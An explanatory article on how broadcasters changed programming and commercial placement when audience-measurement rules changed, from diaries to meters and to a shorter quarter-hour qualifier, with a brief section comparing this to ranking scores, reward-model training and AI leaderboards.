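# How producers of content adapt when an optimization metric changes

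## What is an optimization metric, and who produces for it?

An optimization metric is a measurement that people or systems try to raise because it determines who earns money, reaches an audience or is selected. Radio and television ratings are a long-standing example. *Ratings Analysis* (Webster, Phalen and Lichty, 2000) dates the first American ratings company to 1930, and commercial stations have depended on ratings ever since. Ratings companies have changed their methods many times, and stations have changed their programs and commercial breaks in response. Search engines, video platforms and AI developers now use similar metrics.

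The arrangement has three roles. The producer is anyone whose output the metric measures, in this case the station. The measurer defines and computes the metric, and for American radio and television this is mainly the company Nielsen. The buyer is the advertiser, who pays for airtime based on the metric. Online, the same company often computes the metric and acts on it, as when a video platform scores each video and uses the scores to decide which videos to show.

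A station broadcasts a program, and the measurer observes a sample of listeners and publishes a rating. Advertisers pay more for a higher rating. The station uses the rating to decide what to broadcast next, which affects the next rating. The rating matters so much because listeners pay nothing. Jonathan Levy, an economist at the US Federal Communications Commission, explained in his preface to *Rating the Audience* (2011), by Balnaves, O'Regan and Goldsmith, that a broadcaster who cannot charge the audience lacks the information that prices usually provide about what people value. The size and make-up of the measured audience stand in for a price.

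Napoli (2011), in *Ratings and Audience Measurement*, noted that the industry treats ratings as a currency and has rarely been willing to pay for a second set, since two conflicting counts of the same audience would add cost and haggling. So when the dominant measurer changes its method, competing stations generally all have to accept the change.

Following the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, Balnaves and colleagues treat ratings as an engine that changes the market rather than a camera that only records it. One of their cases is Joseph Creamer, who in 1942 was promotion and research director for the owner of a New York FM station. Creamer worried that advertisers would see FM as a medium for classical music listeners, so he commissioned a Nielsen study, which found listeners in every income group, and showed it to clients. The study could change what advertisers would pay to reach FM listeners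 even though it didn't change who was listening.

### How ratings companies observe an audience

Ratings companies recruit a sample of the public, called panelists, and track what they hear or watch. The cheapest instrument is the diary, a paper booklet in which panelists write down a week of listening or viewing. Panelists carry a radio diary with them, but keep a television diary by the set. Webster and colleagues report that many panelists fill in the diary from memory, that entries thin out toward the end of the week, and that brief or late-night viewing tends to go unrecorded. There is also anecdotal evidence that some people use the diary to vote for programs they think deserve support, whether or not they tuned in.

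A household meter on the television set records when the set is on and which channel it is showing, so the figures don't depend on viewers' memory and can be reported the next day. But it cannot record who is in the room, which is most of what an advertiser wants to know. The people meter, which Nielsen adopted for its national television ratings in 1987, adds a button for each member of the household to press when they sit down and again when they leave. People tire of pressing the buttons, and children are especially unreliable at it.

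The Portable People Meter (PPM), which replaced diaries in the largest US radio markets between 2007 and 2010, requires still less of panelists, who only have to remember to carry a device all day. The device detects an inaudible code that each station hides in its broadcast. It does not distinguish a station the panelist chose from one that happened to be playing nearby.

None of these instruments gives a true picture of the audience, and Napoli notes that the picture changes when the measurement technology does.

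### From minutes to a rating

Radio ratings divide the day into clock quarter-hours, such as 10:00 to 10:15. A station earns credit for a whole quarter-hour once a panelist has listened for a minimum number of minutes within it, called the qualifier. According to Nielsen's *Glossary*, the qualifier is five minutes for diaries and three for the PPM, where it was also five until January 2025. According to the trade site Barrett Media, the minutes need not be consecutive but must fall in the same quarter-hour.

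The number of quarter-hours a station earns depends on when a person listens as well as for how long. A PPM panelist who listens from 10:12 to 10:18 spends three minutes in each of two quarter-hours, so the station earns two quarter-hours under the three-minute rule and none under the five-minute rule. If the same person had listened from 10:05 to 10:11, the station would have earned one quarter-hour under either rule.

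Three quantities summarize the credits:

- Cume (short for cumulative audience) is the number of different people who used the station at least once in the period.
- Time spent listening (TSL) is the average listening credited to each person in the cume.
- Average quarter-hour audience (AQH) is the average number of people credited to the station in a quarter-hour.

An identity connects them:

AQH = cume × TSL in quarter-hours ÷ quarter-hours in the period

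Multiplying a station's number of listeners (cume) by the average number of quarter-hours credited to each (TSL) gives the total credited quarter-hours. Dividing that total by the number of quarter-hours in the period gives the average audience in a quarter-hour (AQH). Nielsen (2024) publishes the same relation rearranged as a formula for TSL. Suppose a station has a weekly cume of 100,000 and a TSL of 8 quarter-hours, or two hours. The usual ratings week covers 6 a.m. to midnight on all seven days, or 504 quarter-hours. The AQH is 100,000 × 8 ÷ 504, about 1,587 people.

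A program director can see the available strategies in the formula. Ten percent more listeners or ten percent more listening per person would each take the station to about 1,746. A less obvious strategy is to get the same minutes of listening to fall where they qualify for credit, because TSL counts credited quarter-hours, not minutes.

The 100,000 people in the example are an estimate. Each panelist represents many people, and the measurer sets the multiplier, or weight, so that the sample matches the population. Webster and colleagues explain that if young men make up 6 percent of the population but 3 percent of the sample, each young man in the sample counts twice. Barrett Media gives examples in which one panelist may represent 5,000 or 1,900 people. At those weights, a cume of 100,000 could be based on 20 or about 53 panelists, respectively.

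Advertisers usually buy the AQH rating, which is AQH as a percentage of the population. Program directors tend to judge themselves by AQH share, the percentage of everyone listening to radio at that moment. The two don't always move together. In a market of one million people, the station above has a rating of 0.16, which the industry rounds to 0.2. If it added 900 people to its average audience, a gain of more than half, its share would jump but its rating would still round to 0.2.

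### Four ways a metric can change

Some changes introduce a new measuring instrument, as when the PPM replaced the diary. National television ratings changed this way in September 2025, when Nielsen moved to a method it calls Big Data + Panel. The method combines a panel of 42,000 homes with data from set-top boxes and smart televisions in roughly 45 million households, according to PPC Land's *Nielsen sets August 31 for seven changes to US TV ratings currency* (2026).

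A new credit rule changes the threshold for credit but not the measuring instrument. For example, the PPM's threshold dropped from five minutes to three. Nielsen's local television service has also just cut its quarter-hour qualifier from five minutes to one (Daily Research News, *Nielsen Upgrades Local TV Data Methods*, 2026).

A measurer can also count a new unit. The people meter, for example, counted individual viewers, while the household meter had counted only television sets. According to PPC Land, Google's advertising service made a similar shift from devices toward people in June 2026, when it began including the other people watching a shared screen in its reach figures.

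Lastly, new weights apply different multipliers to the same observations. According to MarketBeat, Netflix co-chief executive Greg Peters said in April 2026 that a planned revision to the Gauge, Nielsen's regular comparison of streaming with broadcast and cable, "reduces the weight of streaming-only households", which makes streaming look smaller.

Each kind of change gives producers a different incentive. A new instrument changes which listening is counted. A lower qualifier makes shorter visits valuable, and a new unit can make a program that families watch together more valuable than one that people watch alone. New weights change which audiences are worth pursuing. These changes often happen together. Nielsen (2026) made seven changes to its national television ratings on August 31, including wrist-worn meters and a new weighting process, and warned that there was "no guarantee for increased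 ratings".

### Recount and adaptation

When a metric changes, scores change for two reasons. The first is the recount, which is the change in scores that the new metric would cause even if content and audience behaviour stayed the same. The second is adaptation, which is the change in what producers do because the metric changed.

Write M₀ for the old metric and M₁ for the new one, x₀ for the content and audience behaviour before the change and x₁ for the same things some time afterwards. The difference that everyone sees in the published figures then splits in two:

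M₁(x₁) − M₀(x₀) = [M₁(x₀) − M₀(x₀)] + [M₁(x₁) − M₁(x₀)]

The first bracket is the recount. The second is the effect of adaptation, mixed with everything else that happened in the meantime, such as a new competitor or an election. Suppose the station with an AQH of 1,587 would have scored 1,750 in the same week under a lower qualifier. Six months later, after rearranging its schedule, it scores 1,850. A manager who compares the two published figures will credit the new schedule with 263 listeners, although it accounts for at most 100 of them.

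The NFL averaged 18.7 million viewers a game in its 2025 regular season, up from 17.5 million the year before. The league's article, *NFL sees second highest regular season average viewership since 1988*, attributes some of the increase to a change in how Nielsen counts viewers. That change may account for much of the increase. The Current cites a trade estimate that Nielsen's new method, Big Data + Panel, adds 5 to 8 percent to live sports audiences compared with the panel alone, and the two NFL averages differ by about 7 percent. Nielsen had also widened its count of people watching outside the home. The figures are therefore consistent with either large growth in football's audience or almost none.

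A fall in a metric is as easy to misread as a rise. Total-day television impressions among Americans aged 25 to 54 were on average more than 10 percent lower in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier. The Media Rating Council, the industry body that audits ratings services, suspected that the drop came from the measurement rather than a loss of viewers. TV Technology's *MRC Raises Concerns About Nielsen National Big Data + Panel Television Service* reports that the council told Nielsen to change its modeling and weighting or risk losing accreditation.

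The opposite mistake, overlooking adaptation, is probably more common because adaptation can be hard to see. If a recount lowers a station's score by 10 percent and the station makes up the loss by overhauling its programs, the published score barely changes, and an observer concludes that the new metric had no effect. Timing adds to the confusion because a recount takes full effect on the day of the switch, while producers need time to work out what the new rule rewards.

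Measurers can often calculate a recount in advance by running the old and new methods on the same records. The television trade calls the result impact data, and MediaPost's *Oops Nielsen Did It Again* describes it as necessary for buyers and sellers negotiating next season's advertising. This works well for changes to credit rules and weights, because the old records already contain what the new method needs. It works less well for a new instrument, because a paper diary doesn't show what a meter would have detected. The measurer has to run both side by side, usually on different people, which adds sampling error to the comparison.

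No such calculation exists for adaptation, because it depends on what producers think of next. Adaptation is also where Goodhart's law applies. According to this law, a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target.

### The same roles in AI

AI systems reproduce the loop in at least three places, with different people in the producer's seat.

| Setting | Producer | Measurer | Who acts on the number |
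|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast ratings | Stations and networks | Nielsen | Advertisers |
| Ranking score | Publishers and video makers | The platform | The platform |
| Training score | People who supply data | The AI developer | The AI developer |
| Leaderboard | AI developers | The leaderboard operator | Customers and investors |

A ranking score determines which pages a search engine lists, which videos a feed shows, or which sources an AI assistant quotes. It influences publishers much as ratings influence a station, except that the platform can change the formula without negotiating with anyone.

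Developers of language models commonly pay people to compare pairs of answers, then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. Its predictions serve as training scores for the main model's output, and training adjusts the main model toward higher scores. That adjustment happens inside the laboratory, but the raters are producers too. If the developer pays or retains them according to how often they agree with one another, they have a reason to give the answer they expect their colleagues to give. Raters, and the writers whose text a developer selects for training, belong to the upstream population, which consists of the producers whose output becomes the data that a system ranks or learns from.

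A leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models by their results on a test or by users' votes. The developer was the measurer in the earlier example but is the producer here, with the same interest in the scoring rules that a station has in the qualifier.

Recounts can be easier to compute here than in broadcasting, because an operator who has kept the models' old answers can score them again under the new rules and publish the difference. Adaptation is harder to isolate. A developer's next model would probably have been better anyway, so its higher score reflects both ordinary progress and whatever the developer did to suit the new test.

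## What did radio stations change when meters replaced diaries?

Under the diary system, a radio station earned credit only if a panelist remembered listening to it and wrote down its name. Stations in Los Angeles therefore recited their call letters repeatedly so that panelists would remember to write them in the diary, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal.

Stations also arranged their programs around the five-minute qualifier. ArtsJournal describes stations starting a contest at 7:25 a.m. so that a listener who stayed until 7:35 would earn them credit for both the 7:15 and the 7:30 quarter-hours. Music stations played songs through :15, :30 and :45 and kept commercials away from those points.

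When ratings came from diaries, radio stations put their best songs and promotions in the first 15 minutes of the hour, because the diaries showed the most listening then. In Radio World's *PPM Transforms Radio's 'Clock'*, a late 2010 survey of half a dozen programming consultants, Chris Elliott said that the meters showed listening spread evenly through the hour. The early peak had probably come from panelists who rounded their start times to the hour in the diaries.

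### The first metered ratings

Arbitron, which produced American radio ratings until Nielsen bought it in 2013, began its national switch to the PPM in Philadelphia. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Phila. dial-flippers churn radio ratings* reported the first results, for March 8 to April 4, 2007. People aged 12 and over listened for an average of 12.5 hours a week, compared with 20 hours in the previous fall's diaries, but they used five or six stations rather than two or three. Nine stations reached more than a million people a week, compared with only one in the diaries.

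The recorded time a person spent with each station fell from 8 hours a week (20 ÷ 2.5) to about 2.3 (12.5 ÷ 5.5), using the middle of each range. In the ratings formula, the average station's cume more than doubled while its time spent listening fell by about 70 percent. A station with a small, devoted audience was at a disadvantage because the diaries had already counted most of its listeners, which left it little cume to gain. It also lost the long hours those listeners used to write down.

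Philadelphians are unlikely to have given up more than a third of their radio listening over one winter, so most of the difference must have come from the change in measurement. Coleman Insights' *Real PPM Panelists Tell All* (2008) helps to explain where the extra stations came from. The research firm interviewed about 30 former panelists in New York, Philadelphia and Houston and compared their memories with the minute-by-minute records from their meters. The panelists had deliberately chosen only half of the stations in their metered cume. Someone else, such as a coworker or a child in the car, had put on another 19 percent, and the panelists could not account for the remaining 31 percent. Together, these two groups made up only 23 percent of the minutes. The firm warned that the sample was too small for more than a rough guide, but on these figures a station could double its cume while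 still getting most of its listening from people who had chosen it.

The switch to meters changed the rankings before stations had time to adapt much. In Philadelphia, the rock station WMMR rose from sixth to third, and its share of listeners aged 18 to 34 more than doubled. WDAS, which played R&B for adults, fell from second to seventh. Its average audience among people aged 25 to 54, the group it sold to advertisers, dropped by 30 percent.

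### More visits and less talk

The consultants in Radio World's survey agreed that stations should now try to bring listeners back more often instead of holding them longer. A five-minute visit within one quarter-hour earned as much credit as fifteen minutes, and the meter picked up short visits that a diary keeper would have forgotten. Jaye Albright, who advised country stations, said it was no longer enough to get someone to listen on a Thursday at 7:20 a.m. for a chance to win thousands of dollars, because the station needed that person to tune in three or four times a day, every day. Announcers began making "appointments", telling listeners exactly when to come back for an interview or a contest.

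Stations also cut back on talk. Arbitron could now show a station how many people were listening in each minute. According to the Los Angeles Business Journal, Jhani Kaye, program director of the oldies station KRTH, planned to play announcers recordings of their programs alongside these figures so they could see whether people had left during a bad joke. KRTH's announcers cut their banter, and the station enlarged its music library. Other stations played more songs in a row without talk. American Comedy Networks, which supplied comedy to morning shows, offered shorter bits for cities with meters. Sean Ross, a radio researcher and columnist, recalls in *The Return of the Screaming Contest Winner* that stations also aired fewer and shorter listener calls.

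Stations no longer seemed to need to repeat their call letters, since the meter identified them automatically, but not all of them stopped. RadioInsight's *A Station With No Name* notes that KRTH, which had cut a lot of other talk, flourished under the meter with a contest that listeners won by saying a phrase about the station. Coleman Insights had argued that a well-known name still mattered, because its panelists spent most of their listening time with two or three stations they knew well and had saved as presets in the car.

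Some owners also changed the number of commercial breaks. Mark Ramsey (2007), in *The fallout from PPM*, quoted an unconfirmed trade report that Clear Channel was moving all five of its Houston FM stations from three stop sets an hour to two. The longest allowed break would go from four minutes to five, but having fewer breaks would leave more uninterrupted music between them. The report said advertisers were told that the purpose was to raise the PPM numbers. Ramsey doubted that the gain would last, since competitors could copy the schedule at once, leaving every station level again with fewer minutes of commercials to sell.

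### Moving the commercials

At the end of 2009, Arbitron staff advised stations on where to place their commercial breaks. In *The Impact of Spot Loads and Spot Placement on Station Performance*, Snyder (2009) studied the top 15 stations in each of the ten largest markets during October. These stations ran 9 percent of their commercials in the first quarter of the hour and about two thirds in the second and fourth quarters. Snyder calculated that the average station could raise its average quarter-hour (AQH) audience by 35 percent if it earned credit for every quarter-hour in which a regular listener was present. No schedule could capture all of that gain, because some visits are too short. Snyder suggested spreading commercials more evenly and said that a break straddling a quarter-hour boundary "might be an effective strategy".

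A six-minute break from :12 to :18 takes three minutes from each of two quarter-hours and leaves 12 minutes of music in each, so a listener who avoids the commercials can still easily reach the five minutes needed for credit in either one. A break from :20 to :26 falls entirely within one quarter-hour, leaving five minutes of music before it and four after. Someone who tunes in at :16 and leaves when the commercials start has listened for four minutes and earns the station no credit. Someone who tunes in at :26 also earns it none for that quarter-hour.

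The later break does have one advantage, because anyone already listening at :15 who stays until :20 gives the station exactly the five minutes it needs. This is why music stations liked to play songs across the quarter-hour. For a station with two six-minute breaks an hour, the table compares the average number of quarter-hours each schedule earns per listener under the five-minute rule, assuming the random times fall evenly over the 24 minutes of music between breaks.

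| Breaks | Listener tunes in at a random time and leaves when commercials start | Listener tunes in when commercials end and leaves at a random time |
|---|---|---|
| :12–:18 and :42–:48 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| :20–:26 and :50–:56 | 1.38 | 0.63 |
| :19–:25 and :49–:55 | 0.63 | 1.38 |

If the two kinds of listener are equally common, placing breaks on the quarter-hour earns a station about 8 percent more credit than either of the other schedules. It also makes timing errors less harmful. If a break planned for :20 starts one minute early, the station loses more than half the credit from listeners who leave when it begins, while a one-minute error in a break planned for :12 makes little difference. Such errors are common in live radio because songs vary in length.

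Stations probably moved their breaks because meters recorded when listeners changed stations for a few minutes to avoid commercials, which few people writing in a diary from memory would note. If a diary showed someone listening from 8:00 to 9:00, the position of the break within the hour made no difference to the score. The five-minute rule cannot explain the change by itself, because it had applied to diaries too.

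It is uncertain how much a station could gain in practice. *ROI Media's Mark O'Neill at Arbitron Client Conference in Annapolis* (2012) reports that after one station moved its commercials out of the 11:45 quarter-hour, its rating there rose from 0.5 to 0.6, and to 0.8 after several months. However, O'Neill chose a time of day when the total radio audience was growing anyway. Another station removed the commercials from its 5:15 p.m. quarter-hour and doubled them at 5:45. The rating for the 5:15 quarter-hour nearly doubled within two months, but the long break at 5:45 lowered ratings for the rest of the afternoon. Both cases come from a consultant's presentation to clients, and a consultant is likely to choose successes.

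There is better evidence that stations moved their breaks. *Stop Set Placement* (2010), by Media Monitors, a company that logs on-air commercials, compared music stations in markets with and without the PPM on July 5, 2010. Breaks clustered around :20 and :50 past the hour in diary markets, and around :15 and :45 in PPM markets. The company also compared PPM stations with their own schedules on the same days a year earlier and found that twice as many now ran commercials at :15. According to Radio World's *Media Monitors* (2010), the PPM stations had also taken their breaks around :20 and :50 in 2009.

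This is close to the comparison an economist would want, because it shows when PPM stations ran their spot sets before and after, and when diary stations ran theirs at the end. But it lacks a figure for diary stations in 2009. Radio World's *Spot Sets Migrate to Quarter Hours* shows that the year-on-year chart covers only PPM stations. Diary stations with spot sets at :20 and :50 in 2010 had probably used those times all along, since that was the old habit, but the study does not establish this. The comparison between the two kinds of market also rests on one day, July 5, 2010, which was the Monday after Independence Day and a public holiday. PPM markets were larger than diary markets, so their stations could have differed for other reasons. The announcement gives no count of stations. The shift is still plausible, particularly as it followed Arbitron's advice by a few months, but the study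 does not show how much of it the meter caused.

Stations may also have wanted to run commercials when their rivals did, so that listeners who changed stations would only find more commercials. In *Coordination, Differentiation and the Timing of Radio Commercials* (2006), the economist Andrew Sweeting studied airplay logs from 1,094 music stations in 2000 and 2001, years before the PPM arrived. About 15 times as many stations played commercials five minutes before the hour as five minutes after it. Stations may have been matching their rivals, or the same times may simply have suited them all, because of the quarter-hour rule and because many listeners tune in at the top of the hour.

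Sweeting set out a model of this second motive. Suppose a market has N stations, and a fraction θ of each station's listeners will switch to their second-choice station if it is playing music. If n other stations have commercials at the same time, the audience for a station's break, as a fraction of its usual audience, is

1 − θ + θ × n ÷ (N − 1)

In a model with five stations and half of listeners willing to switch, a station keeps half of its audience if it plays commercials alone and all of it if the five stations play them at the same time. If listeners instead turn to a CD or public radio when both of their favorite stations have commercials, as in another version of the model, stations do better by playing commercials at different times.

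To find out which version fits, Sweeting compared markets. If stations want to coordinate, commercials should overlap more where there are fewer stations, and the effect should be strongest when people are driving, because drivers change stations most. The logs showed this pattern. During the morning and afternoon commutes, a market with about four fewer stations had 7 percent more overlap. But the effect was fairly small. Two rock stations that each played 12 minutes of commercials an hour would overlap for 144 seconds if they chose times at random, and for 191 seconds if each followed the national pattern for such stations. When they were in the same market, they overlapped for about 202 seconds. *The Strategic Timing of Radio Commercials* (Sweeting, 2009) again found that stations wanted to coordinate but that the result was "far from perfect".

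Stations clustered their commercials under diaries too, so the evidence of the meter's influence is the cluster's new position, not the clustering itself. Sweeting's results also suggest that once a few large stations had moved to :15, their rivals had a reason to follow even if the new position earned them no extra credit.

Fred Jacobs, a consultant writing for Jacobs Media, blamed the result on timidity. Whole companies had adopted what the trade called the "bow tie" clock, with breaks around :15 and :45, and in some cities nearly every station stopped the music at once. Jacobs thought this would drive listeners to streaming services. He remembered diary-era breaks as more varied, although Sweeting's logs suggest that they had clustered too. Jon Miller, Arbitron's director of programming services, replied that the company had only put forward a theory about maximizing credit and had never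 imagined that the industry would "take it so literally". Miller now advised stations to look first at what their competitors were doing. If Jacobs was right, a station could gain by playing music while the others ran commercials. But when stations took breaks together, listeners had more trouble avoiding the commercials, which helped the stations keep advertisers happy.

### Did the new programming rules work?

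By early 2009, radio programmers had something close to a standard set of rules for the meters: talk less often and more briefly, shorten the recorded station announcements, keep telling listeners when to return, and limit commercials to two breaks an hour. In *The Clichés Of PPM* (2009), written for Edison Research, Sean Ross checked these rules against the stations that were doing well. Early that year, Ross listened to one daytime hour on each of Philadelphia's 17 main music stations and timed the talk, promotions and commercials.

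The successful stations often broke these rules. WBEB, tied for second place in the city, had five talk breaks in its hour, none shorter than 20 seconds. WOGL, the next most popular music station, had eight, and ran 13 minutes of commercials. WMMR broadcast almost five minutes of interview and introduction in a single break. WNUW, which had no daytime announcer and only seven minutes of commercials, tied for 13th. Three hip-hop stations competing for the same audience did the most to promise listeners something later in the hour, and all three had low ratings. Five of the ten leading stations ran songs together without talk. All but three stations kept to two breaks an hour, so following that rule could hardly distinguish the successful stations from the others.

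Ross acknowledged that a single hour per station is thin evidence. The comparison also doesn't show what would have happened to WBEB if it had talked less. Struggling stations may have followed the rules most closely because they were struggling, which would make the rules look worse than they were. But the gaps are large enough to rule out brevity alone as the cause of good ratings. Ross thought that competition within a format mattered more, and that a station with no direct rival could break many of the rules and still do well. Programmers may have worked on the length of announcements because they could change it quickly, whereas they had no control over whether they had a rival.

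Arbitron's own figures give the rules only modest support. In Snyder's sample, the top-ranked stations played 10.1 minutes of commercials an hour, about the same as the 10.4 minutes on low-ranked stations. Music stations that kept between a quarter and a half of their commercials in the second and fourth quarter-hours had average ranks between 5.3 and 7.1, depending on the age group. Those that put at least three quarters of their commercials there had average ranks between 7.3 and 7.9. That difference could come from placement, or from popular stations having better programming and managers.

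### The formats that lost ground

Some stations blamed the Portable People Meter for lost ratings and revenue. At KJLH, a Los Angeles station owned by Stevie Wonder and aimed at Black listeners, audience share fell from about 1.3 percent under diaries to 0.4 percent under meters. "We didn't lose 100,000 listeners overnight," general manager Karen Slade told the Los Angeles Business Journal in 2009. She said revenue had fallen by as much as 37 percent in some months. The station, which had served as a forum for the city's Black community, cut back on talk and played more music, and its share rose to 0.6 percent.

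Slade's complaint about the recount is persuasive, since no audience shrinks by two thirds on the day a new measurement begins. The revenue figure is harder to interpret because Los Angeles switched to the PPM in October 2008, in the middle of the financial crisis, and Slade named the economy as one cause. Revenue also fell much less than the share did, so advertisers evidently did not cut spending in proportion to the new rating. A comparison with similar stations in cities that still used diaries would help separate the effect of the meter from that of the recession, but the newspaper does not offer one.

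The recovery from 0.4 to 0.6 percent is weak evidence that playing more music worked. Arbitron had about 3,300 meters in Los Angeles County. Even if everyone carrying one had been listening to the radio at once, 0.4 percent would have been 13 people and 0.6 percent would have been 20. Far fewer were listening at any one time, so a handful of panelists joining or leaving could have produced the same rise.

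Black and Hispanic broadcasters suspected that the panel was at fault. The FCC's *Impact of Arbitron Audience Ratings Measurements on Radio Broadcasters* (2009) records their claim that homes with only cell phones made up 5 to 6 percent of the sample, when 19.3 percent of Hispanic and 18.3 percent of Black households had no other phone. Arbitron answered that Black, Hispanic and young adult panelists made up a larger part of the PPM sample, on average, than of the diary sample. Both can be true, because a panel can include enough Black listeners overall and still miss the younger ones without a landline. The dispute became political, and Adweek's *Arbitron Grilled by House Committee* reports that the Media Rating Council had not accredited the service in 31 of its 33 markets by December 2009.

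Houston was one of the two cities where the council had accredited the PPM, and Ross found that R&B and hip-hop stations there did well after some ups and downs. In Philadelphia, where the council's audit committee had voted against accreditation, most such stations struggled. Poor samples could explain the difference, but so could competition. Houston's leading hip-hop station had only one direct competitor, with a weak signal, while three hip-hop stations in Philadelphia were dividing one audience. Two cities are too few to show which factor mattered more.

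Arbitron's chief executive, Michael Skarzynski, told a House committee in December 2009 that the PPM was not the cause of minority broadcasters' difficulties and that urban adult contemporary, the R&B format for adults, was now the most listened-to format. He also pointed to the recession and broadcasters' debts, according to Radio Business Report's *Testimony summaries from PPM hearing*. Charles Warfield, whose company owned 17 stations aimed mainly at Black audiences, testified at the same hearing that the switch from diaries had reduced their ratings disproportionately (*Statement of Charles M. Warfield, Jr*, 2009). The format's popularity does not refute him, because a format's total combines many stations and can be the highest even when individual stations score far below their old diary ratings.

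Stations also switched both to and from Spanish-language formats. Jeff Liberman of the broadcaster Entravision said that ratings for Los Angeles's Spanish-language stations had fallen by an average of 20 percent. KLVE fell from first in the city to fifth, and KSCA from third to 18th. In Philadelphia, Clear Channel replaced a Spanish-language station with alternative rock. Yet in January 2009 the Los Angeles rock station Indie 103.1 switched to regional Mexican music, which suggests that the meter had not made Spanish-language radio a poor business everywhere.

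Indie 103.1 blamed the ratings system when it left the air. Edison Research's *Is The People Meter The Enemy Of New Music?* (2009) questioned that explanation. The station's share had already fallen to 0.6 under diaries, not far above the 0.3 to 0.4 of its last months, and it broadcast on two small signals in a sprawling city. It had depended on persuading advertisers to pay a premium for its few listeners, which became harder in a recession. The article also listed the ten leading stations in each of ten PPM markets in December 2008. Of those 100 places, 43 went to stations that mainly played current music, 38 to stations that mainly played older music, and 19 to news, talk and sports stations. The meter had evidently not driven new music off the radio, though a list of leading stations cannot show how much room remained for small stations that experimented.

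Smooth jazz is the clearest example of a format that stations dropped. When WNWV near Cleveland abandoned it in December 2009 after 22 years, the station blamed the change in ratings method. *SMOOTH JAZZ WNWV 107.3 THE WAVE BITS THE DUST!* (2010) reports that stations in New York, Houston, Washington, Philadelphia and Chicago had already done the same. The article also cites the audience's age as a cause. In early PPM figures, the average smooth jazz listener was in their mid-50s, about ten years older than the average radio listener in Cleveland, and advertisers generally wanted younger people. A panelist's age doesn't depend on the ratings method, so the format would have had trouble selling advertising under either system.

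Edison Research's *When Kenny G Was an Urban Artist* (2008) traced smooth jazz's decline to before the meter. The format had depended on listeners who grew up hearing jazz and R&B on the same stations, and radio had split those audiences in the late 1980s. In Houston, one of the first cities with the PPM, the smooth jazz station's ratings were still within their range for the previous two years. The meter may have hastened the end of a format that was already losing its audience, but it is much less convincing as the sole cause.

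The classical station WETA was among Washington's ten leading stations in December 2008, according to Edison Research's list, although classical radio might have been expected to suffer in the same way because of its devoted listeners and specialized music. One station cannot establish how the format fared nationally, but it shows that a specialized format could do well under the meter.

The cases suggest that meters sharply lowered the measured audiences of stations with small, loyal followings, and that some of these stations lost substantial income. We don't know how much of that loss was due to the meter and how much to the recession. The effect on programming is easier to see, because managers acted on the new numbers whether or not they trusted them. Ross (2023) reports in *Fifteen Years Later, PPM Casts a Shadow* that the early rules have loosened: announcements run longer again, some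 stations have moved their breaks away from the usual times, and programmers once more value announcers with personality. But Ross thinks the industry accepted the falls in R&B and Spanish-language ratings too readily and dismantled those stations' popular shows too fast. In many cities, one R&B station and one Spanish-language broadcaster recovered while the others kept struggling. After 15 years of training announcers to say little, stations had few people left who knew how to do the older kind of show.

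## What happens when only the counting rule changes?

The switch from diaries to meters changed both the instrument and the panel, and it happened at about the same time as a recession. In January 2025 Nielsen made a much narrower change, cutting the qualifier from five minutes to three in its 48 PPM markets while keeping the meter. Jon Miller, Nielsen's vice president of audience insights, told Barrett Media that the company only had to change how it tabulated the ratings.

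Because the meter keeps minute-by-minute records, Nielsen could recount May 2024, a month that was already over, under the three-minute rule. According to Nielsen's *Modernizing PPM Audio Measurement* (2024), AQH was 24 percent higher on average, 22 to 29 percent higher in individual markets, and 28 percent higher among people aged 18 to 34. The programs and the listening were identical in both counts, so the rule change caused the entire increase.

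### Which listening gained credit

In Nielsen's data, 45 percent of listening occasions were shorter than five minutes. The median occasion that earned no credit lasted three minutes, and Miller gave this as a reason for setting the new minimum there. Bouvard (2025) reported in *Nielsen Portable People Meter AM/FM Radio Audiences* that 23 percent of all occasions lasted three or four minutes. Stations used to get no credit for these occasions, but most now count as a quarter-hour of listening.

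Longer visits that cross a quarter-hour boundary also gained credit. In an example from RAMP's *Moneyball*, a visit from :27 to :35 used to count as one quarter-hour and now counts as two.

It is possible to work out what an average visit gains. Nielsen found that people tune in about equally often at every minute of the hour, and it counts whole minutes. Call the length of the visit L and the qualifier q, with L at least as long as q. A visit earns credit in a particular quarter-hour if it starts no more than L − q minutes before that quarter-hour begins and at least q minutes before it ends, which allows 16 + L − 2q starting minutes. Since a new quarter-hour begins every 15 minutes, the average credit is

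quarter-hours credited = (16 + L − 2q) ÷ 15

Multiplying this by 15 gives the minutes of credited listening, L + 16 − 2q. The table includes the one-minute qualifier that Nielsen plans for 2027.

| Actual length of visit | Credited, five-minute rule | Credited, three-minute rule | Credited, one-minute rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 minutes | 0 | 13 | 17 |
| 5 minutes | 11 | 15 | 19 |
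| 20 minutes | 26 | 30 | 34 |

The cut to three minutes adds four credited minutes to every visit of five minutes or more. That fits Miller's observation in early 2025 that time spent listening was rising more than cume, with most of the new credit coming from panelists the stations already reached.

### Why ratings rose by 14 percent instead of 24

Average quarter-hour (AQH) audience was 14 percent higher in 2025 than in 2024, according to Radio Ink's *3MQ at One*. At an online industry meeting, Miller had already attributed a similar shortfall in the January figures to radio losing 8 to 9 percent of its audience every year. That explanation fits the 2025 figure, since a 24 percent gain combined with an 8 percent loss leaves a net gain of about 14 percent. If Miller is right, radio's audience shrank by about 8 percent in a year when its ratings rose.

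Earlier figures give this explanation some support. Nielsen's *PPM 3-minute Qualifier Debut* reports an average January and February audience of 7.14 million in 2023 and 6.53 million in 2024, a fall of 8 percent. But the audience fell only 4 percent the year before and grew slightly in 2022, so 8 percent is not an established annual rate of decline.

The measured gain also depends on which months are compared. When Bouvard (2025) compared spring 2025 with fall 2024, AQH was up by 17 to 19 percent, depending on the age group. Those surveys are only half a year apart, and over that time a decline of 8 percent a year would reduce a 24 percent gain to about 19 percent. The comparison also avoids some seasonal distortion, because radio listening tends to peak in both spring and fall.

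A uniform decline in listening doesn't explain all the results. Young adults were supposed to gain the most from the new rule, but in January and February 2025 the audience aged 18 to 34 was only 9 percent larger than a year before. With a 28 percent gain from the recount, that implies underlying listening fell by about 15 percent. Over the full year every group grew by 13 to 15 percent, which implies that young adults' listening fell by at least 10 percent. In Atlanta and Baltimore, ratings fell from January 2024 to January 2025, although the recount should have raised them by 24 and 23 percent. For that to happen, listening under a constant rule would have had to fall by about 19 percent in each city. Changes in who was on the panel seem a more likely cause than a collapse in listening in two cities, but Miller offered no explanation.

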